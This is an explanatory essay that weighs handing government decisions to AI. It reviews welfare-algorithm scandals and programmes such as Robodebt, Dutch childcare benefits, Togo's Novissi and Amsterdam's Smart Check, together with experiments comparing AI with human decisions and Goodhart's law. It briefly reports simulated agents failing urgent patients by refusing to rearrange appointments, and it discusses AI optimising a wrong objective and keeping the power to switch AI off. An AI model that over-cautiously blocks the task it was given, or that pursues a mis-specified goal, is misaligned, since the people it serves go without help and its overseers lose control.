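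An AI in charge should be compared with human institutions that consult AI, because governments already use AI for advice and will use much better AI in future. Cures, forecasts and cheaper deliveries would come either way, so the added benefit of a handover would be limited to preventing deaths that follow from bad incentives and indifference. Some human institutions have already done far better than others at preventing these deaths. UNICEF thinks the world could save 17.4 million children by 2030, which would only require other countries to match the death rates that rich countries already have under human government.

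## Automated decisions in real welfare programmes

Governments and hospitals already let software decide, or help decide, who gets money and care. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme billed more than 400,000 people for debts they did not lawfully owe. In Togo, an emergency programme used mobile phone records to look for the rural poor, and missed fewer of them than any other method available to the government at the time would have.

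Robodebt used arithmetic that a clerk could do with a calculator, and most of the other systems score people and sort them by score. They are better evidence of what organisations do once software has made decisions cheap than of what a very capable AI could do. The cases the public hears about are also unrepresentative, because lawyers and journalists look for failures and few people study systems that pay the right people on time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a non-profit, has counted at least 11 cases of American states using algorithms to help distribute benefits, often with troubling results. Michigan, for instance, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

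### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit shrank as their earnings rose. The tax office held only yearly totals. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two records and asked people to explain any differences, sometimes with payslips several years old. If someone could not or did not answer, the system applied what the department called income averaging. It spread the yearly figure evenly over the year, or over whatever period the employer had given, and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income.

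Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system counts that average as her income in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported none, and calculates that she must pay back part of her benefits.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody on the same wage all year, but it often gave wrong results for people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours, and that students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

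The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the former judge Catherine Holmes led from August 2022, found that the department's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Mortgage Business, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts before it ended in November 2019.

Officials had the information they needed to see that the formula was bad. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that raising debts this way would not accord with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved in 2015 contained no mention of the problem. Before the scheme, staff investigated discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers, and completed about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week. It could go this fast because people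 who received a letter now had to prove that they did not owe the debt, which the department had previously had to establish.

Many people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to a higher body, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme also survived several inquiries by oversight agencies. It stopped only when a legal aid service took one woman's debt to the Federal Court and the government conceded it was invalid.

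In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what it had set out to collect. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the compensation is tax-free and due before the end of 2026. Some of the harm cannot be repaired, and the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

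### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software played a smaller part in a scandal that did even more political damage. The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits, and from 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the score, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

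The model influenced which parents officials checked, but the rules officials then applied ruined families. If a parent could not document a small part of her own contribution to the childcare bill, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. It refused instalment plans to parents it had labelled as fraudulent or grossly negligent. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

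Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. In 2014 officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. A lawyer for some of these parents, a few journalists and two members of parliament spent years exposing the affair.

According to the Pulitzer Center's article, the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It is unclear how many of them the model had selected. A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. It had already promised every recognised victim at least €30,000.

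### Spending as a proxy for illness

A model can also work exactly as intended and still direct help to the wrong people. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated needs extra nursing and easier access to appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) compared one hospital's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients with the patients' medical records. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, which took in the top 3 per cent of scores, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the software had treated equally sick patients equally,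 Black patients would have made up 47 per cent of those above the threshold, rather than 18 per cent.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, and even perfect predictions would have left the bias in place, because cost understated how sick Black patients were.

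The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a new score that predicted health as well as cost, which removed 84 per cent of the bias. The study also made a rare comparison with human judgement. Doctors could consider the original score and decide for themselves whom to enrol, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than the new score did.

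### Togo's Novissi payments

The most favourable evidence comes from Togo, where more than half the population lives in poverty. In April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working, the government launched a cash programme called Novissi. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained nothing about wealth, so it began with informal workers around the capital, identified by the occupation on their voter registration. About 510,000 people received roughly $20 a month, though they were not necessarily the poorest.

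The government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers to reach the rural poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. The researchers first used satellite-based wealth estimates to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their living conditions and trained a model to predict poverty from how people used their phones. The model scored the other subscribers in the 100 cantons, and those it ranked as poorest could receive money. The budget covered 29 per cent of people in those cantons.

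To test the method, the team calculated what share of the poorest 29 per cent each way of choosing recipients would have missed, both in the actual rural programme and in a hypothetical national one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, imaginary national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
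| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm work) | 59% | 48% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard, with a full registry | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test, with a full registry | no data | 37% |

In the rural programme, selecting people by phone data was more accurate than any other method available to the government, but it still missed more than half of the poorest. A country with an up-to-date registry of all households could do much better with a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from information such as what it owns. The 37 per cent figure for that test assumes perfect calibration, and real tests become less accurate as they age. The phone method's precision also fell, by 10 to 14 per cent, when the model or the phone data were 18 months old. That loss was nearly as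 large as the method's gain over choosing by area.

The model's errors were only one reason poor people did not receive the money. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then picked out 47 per cent of the truly poor. If these steps were independent, only about one in seven of the poorest would have passed all three. The true share was probably higher, because people who fail at one step tend to fail at others too. Among phone users, the model was no more likely to miss poor women than poor men. But only 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men, and nobody could receive the money without access to one.

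The researchers helped to design the system they were judging. For the rural programme they had no direct measure of who was poor, so they used an estimate that captures about half of the variation in what people consume. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by the same team, describes a randomised trial of Novissi. In surveys, people who had received the cash reported better food security and mental health. The researchers could not detect this improvement from phone records, although the records were good enough to rank people by poverty.

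Novissi is good evidence that software can improve decisions about poverty when a government has to act fast and knows little about its people. The same software would make decisions worse in a country with good records. Ministers also kept the main choices for themselves, including whether to concentrate on the poorest cantons, so they delegated only a narrow part of the decision to the software.

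### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam officials began work on the city's own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems. A caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first reading, send fewer people to investigators and catch more applications with real errors.

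Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city let journalists examine the system, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives their analysis.

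The first version of the model flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch citizenship, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. A foreign applicant was therefore about 30 per cent more likely to face a mistaken investigation. But a third of the flags on foreign applicants were mistaken, compared with two-fifths of those on Dutch applicants, so by this measure the model looks unfair to the Dutch.

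When one group's applications contain more errors than another's, reducing the bias on one of these measures generally increases it on another. A flawless model would flag nobody wrongly, but it would still investigate one group more often. With any real model, somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more. The city chose to spread mistaken investigations evenly across groups, because of the harm they do. Its Participation Council, a panel of welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to the experiment itself. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and it asked the city to stop.

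Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before they introduce software. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. The city then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which removed most of the model's bias against foreigners. After this change, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. The city reported in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

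These results did not hold when the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. It flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applicants, and the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The reversal is harder to explain and, with so few applications, may be partly due to chance. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because sources disagree about their role in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside it.

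Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the pilot, plus €35,000 on consultants. In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to assess applicants again. The city went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on that bias, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, reasonably thinks the return to caseworkers also needed defending. The pilot justified dropping this model, but it was not good evidence that applicants were better off without one.

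### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI called Diella the title of minister but has so far given it very little to do. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot for the state's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". According to the Tirana Times, the presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him responsible for Diella, so a human is still legally accountable for what it does.

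Public contracts pay for hospitals, roads and schools, and bribery diverts some of that money. Diella could test whether an AI can bypass corrupt officials, but more than a year later the test has not begun. Reports differ on the timetable. According to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026), published on 7 October, reports that she expected it to start in autumn 2026.

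The government has been inconsistent about what Diella will decide. 24 Orë reported in *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje, Rama nga Parisi* that Rama told a forum in Paris on 10 November that he wanted procurement to run entirely on AI. A week later he presented a new procurement model in which AI would support every step but humans would still make the decisions. The Media and Information Agency reported in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that the government was then about to start building the electronic system and was still preparing Diella to supervise technical specifications, price limits and bid evaluation. The same day, Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

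Rama also said in his speech that contracts awarded without open competition had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If those figures are right, Albania made most of its progress on this measure through ordinary reform, before Diella had any part in awarding contracts.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the director and deputy director face charges, that nobody had been indicted by August, and that the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders. The case still exposes a weakness in the plan, because bidders who cannot bribe Diella could bribe the people who maintain it to change the data it receives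 or the rules by which it ranks bids.

### Software faults and institutional faults

Better software would have prevented some of this harm. Australian employers now report each worker's pay every payday, so the benefits agency no longer has to guess from yearly totals. The hospital software needed a different target, and Smart Check at least needed a higher threshold. Faults like these are also easier to correct because they are uniform. The manufacturer could reduce the bias for every patient at once by changing its score, whereas Amsterdam would have to change its caseworkers' habits one by one. But a uniform fault can also harm more people, since Robodebt's formula applied to the whole country, while a careless caseworker harms only her own clients.

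The other faults came from the institutions' aims and their unwillingness to listen to criticism. The Australian and Dutch agencies put the burden of proof on people who often could not meet it, and carried on after lawyers or tribunals told them they were wrong. Robodebt, the Dutch childcare model and Smart Check all searched for people who might have received too much. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. Such an algorithm would use much the same techniques. A far more capable AI with Robodebt's instructions would have calculated the debts correctly, but it would still have looked only for money to recover.

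Supporters of letting an AI decide can fairly count these cases as part of the bad human record. An AI in charge would have no minister to protect, and nobody would need to hide legal advice from it. But most of the corrections came from courts, journalists, members of parliament and researchers with access to the records, all outside the organisation making the mistake. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm to the city council, where other parties would rightly have criticised him. Outsiders can correct mistakes only if somebody has to act on what they find. In Australia, the tribunal began ruling against averaging in 2017, but the department kept using it for more than two years.

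## Experiments that compare AI and human decisions about welfare

Software has often matched or beaten people when researchers gave both the same decision and scored the results. But much of this evidence comes from games and simulations. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved medical notes without clearly improving patients' health.

### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the comparison in a 1954 book on whether clinicians or formulas make better predictions about patients. A clinician weighs test scores and case history in her head, while a formula adds up the same kind of information using fixed weights that a statistician has worked out from past cases. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of such predictions about health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formulas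 were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

One advantage of formulas is that they always give the same answer for the same facts, while a tired or impressed expert may not. But these studies cover only predictions that someone could later check, and counting correct predictions treats all mistakes alike. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to where each draws the line between sick and well. A doctor who calls more people sick misses fewer illnesses but treats more healthy people. Whether that is better depends on how bad each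 mistake is, which accuracy figures don't measure.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does, but a friend knows he has just broken his leg, the friend should ignore the formula. Human oversight of AI relies on people recognizing such exceptions without mistaking ordinary cases for them.

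### A redistribution rule that players voted for

Deciding about welfare involves dividing up resources as well as making predictions. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to divide resources in an online game played for real money. Most of them worked at the AI company DeepMind.

In each round of a four-person game, one "head" player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Everyone privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among the players. They play ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, then vote on which referee to use for the last few rounds. A referee's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote.

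Suppose the head player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others have 2 each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard ways of dividing it give very different results:

| Rule | Head player puts in 5, gets back | Each other player puts in 2, gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
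| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under equal shares, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so each does better by contributing nothing and taking a share of what others put in. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes this incentive but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to contribute more but the head player did not, which left less to share.

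To find a better rule, the researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The program tried different ways of dividing the fund among the imitation players, and its reward was their votes. Finally, the researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

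The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. Among 2,508 new players, it won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the starting positions were most unequal, it got 47 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to half to show a real difference.

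Koster and his colleagues also compared the AI with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63 per cent preferred the AI's rule. The human referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had, and were less willing than the AI to punish a head player who contributed less than they could.

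In another test, the researchers replaced the imitation players with simulated ones that cared only about their own winnings. The rule the AI learned from them paid mostly the poorer players, who were the majority. When real people played under this rule, the richer players soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. Of the 736 participants, 57 per cent preferred the original rule. The AI therefore needed data on how people actually behave rather than a theory of how rational people would behave.

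The experiment is good evidence that an AI can invent a popular rule for a small, well-defined problem. But the players were internet users in Britain and the United States, who played for about half an hour and earned at most £8. The human referees also trained for only an hour, much less than the AI, and competed against it with only one division of starting coins. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government", and that elected people should still put policies into effect.

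Members of the same team later tried a harder game, in which players can exhaust a shared pool by taking too much. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' (2024) *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the AI was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who did not give back. Players earned more than under the simpler rules. The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote an explainable rule that worked about as well, and players liked it better. An AI can thus discover a policy that people can understand and run without it, which weakens the case for leaving the AI in charge.

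Neither study repeats the original game with people from other countries. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) calls it an open question whether such learned rules would sustain cooperation when people draw on many local, overlapping pools, such as wells or fisheries. It studies this question in simulation.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

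In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) gave an AI planner a larger job, setting income tax. The workers, which are also AI programs, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, and they differ in how much they earn from building. Each worker learns to maximise its own satisfaction, which falls with work and rises with money, though less with each extra coin. At the start of each of ten simulated years, the planner sets the tax rate for each income band, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner learns at the same time as the workers, so each has to adapt to the other.

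The researchers chose two measures of social welfare and used one or the other as the planner's reward. The first was the workers' average satisfaction, with more weight on those who earned less. The second was equality multiplied by total production.

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how much people's earnings respond to tax. In a very simple economy, where the formula is known to be right, the AI found nearly the same tax rates. In the economy with trade and four workers, the AI beat the formula by 8 per cent on the first measure and 12 per cent on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent.

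The AI did better because it could account for how the workers affected one another, which Saez's formula ignores. When a high tax discouraged the best builder, he bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sold them lost income even though the tax didn't apply to them. The AI's taxes still did better even though the best-paid workers learned to avoid tax by moving income between years.

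These results come from a simulated economy of wood, stone and houses, in which the workers were four or ten programs. The experiment compared the AI's taxes with Saez's formula, a simplified version of the American tax schedule and no tax, but not with the decisions of a finance ministry. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the AI's taxes balanced equality and production 16 per cent better than Saez's formula. That advantage disappeared when people recruited online replaced the programs, although the AI's taxes still did better on the measure that gives poorer workers more weight.

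Later researchers have extended the method without bringing it much closer to use. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applied it to pandemic policy, using a simulation fitted to real data, but called the work a proof of concept and did not endorse the learned policies for actual policymaking. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets the taxes, and in one version the simulated workers can vote at the end of the year to replace it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the simulation including every way people can respond. Real taxpayers can emigrate, work for cash or vote out the government.

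### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most primary care. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It checks an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must read a red warning before they continue, but they can ignore its advice.

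*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinical officers who had an AI tool with officers who did not, across 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Independent doctors judged from the notes that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which had an interest in the result. The tool also prompts officers to write fuller notes, which may have affected the doctors' ratings.

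A randomised trial in the same network had less encouraging results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 officers but not to 51 others, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Researchers phoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because a patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

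Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and they conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and a small one possible. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

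The notes did improve, in that reviewers were considerably more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in those of officers who had the tool. The tool cost about four cents per patient and was associated with a 15-cent fall in spending on antibiotics. But good notes are only a proxy for good health, and most people who visit such clinics recover anyway. Penda also had little room to improve. A few years earlier, it had introduced a simple system of decision trees and other quality measures, and compliance with national guidelines had risen from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. The tool might help more in a rural clinic with little supervision, and a current model would probably give better advice than GPT-4o.

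Officers often failed to act on good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 20 per cent fully and 57 per cent partly. The panel thought the officers' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. Since the AI could only advise, the trial doesn't show how patients would have fared if the AI had made the decisions, but it suggests that some of the AI's value was lost because officers didn't always act on its advice.

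### Whether a human overseer improves the decisions

People can also accept advice they should reject. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool, and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Officers could overrule the AI, but in 67 of these visits they copied all or part of the harmful advice into their final notes. They also neglected useful advice, making no changes in response to the AI in 62 per cent of all visits, although reviewers judged most of its answers helpful. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm.

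In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. But people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, and decided no better than people who used other methods such as an ordinary internet search, as Reuters reported. The cases were made up, so people may have tried less hard than they would when ill.

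The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of tasks. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations (a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable) worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI improved results when the humans were better alone, but adding humans made results worse when the AI was better alone.

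Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this was the reason.

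The result depends on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, the ones that included the AI alone. The researchers checked their agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Picking the better of two performers after seeing their scores also slightly overstates the winner's ability, because some of any lead is luck. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction, so the loss is unlikely to be caused by the method.

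If a superintelligent AI made better decisions than any official, an official who reconsidered each one would probably make them worse. This is a serious argument against requiring human approval for every decision, but a much weaker one against keeping the power to stop the system. A hospital could let an AI set every dose without a doctor's approval and still switch it off if deaths began to rise. That power is mainly for limiting the damage from rare disasters or a wrong goal. The experiments can't show how much this protection is worth, because they mostly measure average performance on ordinary tasks.

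### One AI for everyone or one for each person

A government using AI to allocate scarce appointments or money could have a single system serve everyone, or have each citizen's own AI negotiate with the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios, with up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Lampinen works at Anthropic, and the other two did the research through its fellowship programme.

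In the scenarios most relevant to welfare, patients with urgent problems contact a clinic that has no free appointments. To get one of them seen in time, an AI has to give them a routine patient's appointment and find that patient another slot. The researchers counted a success only if the AI did both. Either a single AI coordinator handled all the calls, or each of the 17 to 52 callers had their own AI agent. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the coordinator did better than the separate agents with every model. It succeeded in 93 per cent of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, compared with 57 per cent for the separate agents, and in 85 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 70 per cent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap was much smaller for three of the five models.

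Separate agents also did worse at sharing a computing budget, merging software changes and placing group orders. In the budget scenarios, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often committed to the order before the message arrived.

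Better rules can prevent many of these failures and do much of what a central decision-maker does. When the researchers told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. For group orders, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded when the researchers blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 per cent when they simply ran them again.

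The set-up was also more favourable to the coordinator than real life would be, because the coordinator received every request directly and nobody had a reason to exaggerate. The experiment therefore tests Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, but not the problem of misreported needs. A real coordinator that rewarded urgent need would soon lead many patients to exaggerate their urgency. It would also hold more power than any of the separate agents.

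### Success at a goal that someone else chose

An experimenter has to decide what counts as a good result before judging whether an AI achieved it. The AI Economist used two measures. With ten workers, the AI learned different taxes for each measure. The ranking of the human-designed taxes also changed: Saez's formula always beat the American schedule on the first measure but often lost to it on the second. With more computing power, the AI would have found better taxes for either measure, but the experiment still would not have established which measure a country ought to use.

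An experiment's scoring can contain a judgment about welfare that is hard to notice. In the clinic scenarios, many Opus 5 agents offered an urgent patient a later day because they would not move someone else's routine appointment. The researchers counted this as a failure, which was sensible given how they described the patients' needs. But a routine patient may have waited months and taken unpaid leave to come, and the researchers decided how much her claim should count when they designed the score.

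Democratic AI comes closest to avoiding this problem. Koster and colleagues had the AI learn from votes instead of telling it what a fair division was, and it found a rule that none of the standard theories had proposed. This shows that an AI can discover something about what people want, which matters for alignment. Still, the researchers chose majority vote as the goal, counted every vote equally and had people judge from their experience of a short game. They acknowledge that a majority could use such a system against a minority and suggest changing the AI's objective to protect minorities, but someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly.

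An experiment could not easily test whether an AI chooses goals well, because researchers would already need to know the right goals, and people disagree about those. Diagnoses are easier to score because researchers can find out what the patient had. Researchers could ask people whether they approve of the AI's chosen goals, but a very capable AI might persuade them to approve of bad ones.

Skill at pursuing a goal also does not make the goal more likely to be a good one. The program that learned to win votes did so because the researchers rewarded it for votes. If they had rewarded it for enriching the head player at everyone else's expense, it would have started learning to do that instead.

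## The theory of optimising the wrong objective

An AI whose objective leaves out something people value may help them at first but, as it pursues the objective harder, leave them worse off than before. Economists and psychologists noticed the same pattern in central banks and schools decades before AI researchers worked out when it has to happen.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it troublesome. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England during those years, when central banks were setting targets for the money supply because it had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he writes that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and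 1974 might have weakened such relationships anyway, but that the ones the banks had chosen as targets seemed to break down most. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a joke, that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

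Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In 1976 Campbell gave the example of school tests, whose scores are a fair guide to what pupils know as long as teachers teach normally. Once teachers aim for higher scores, the scores are a less reliable guide and the teaching gets worse.

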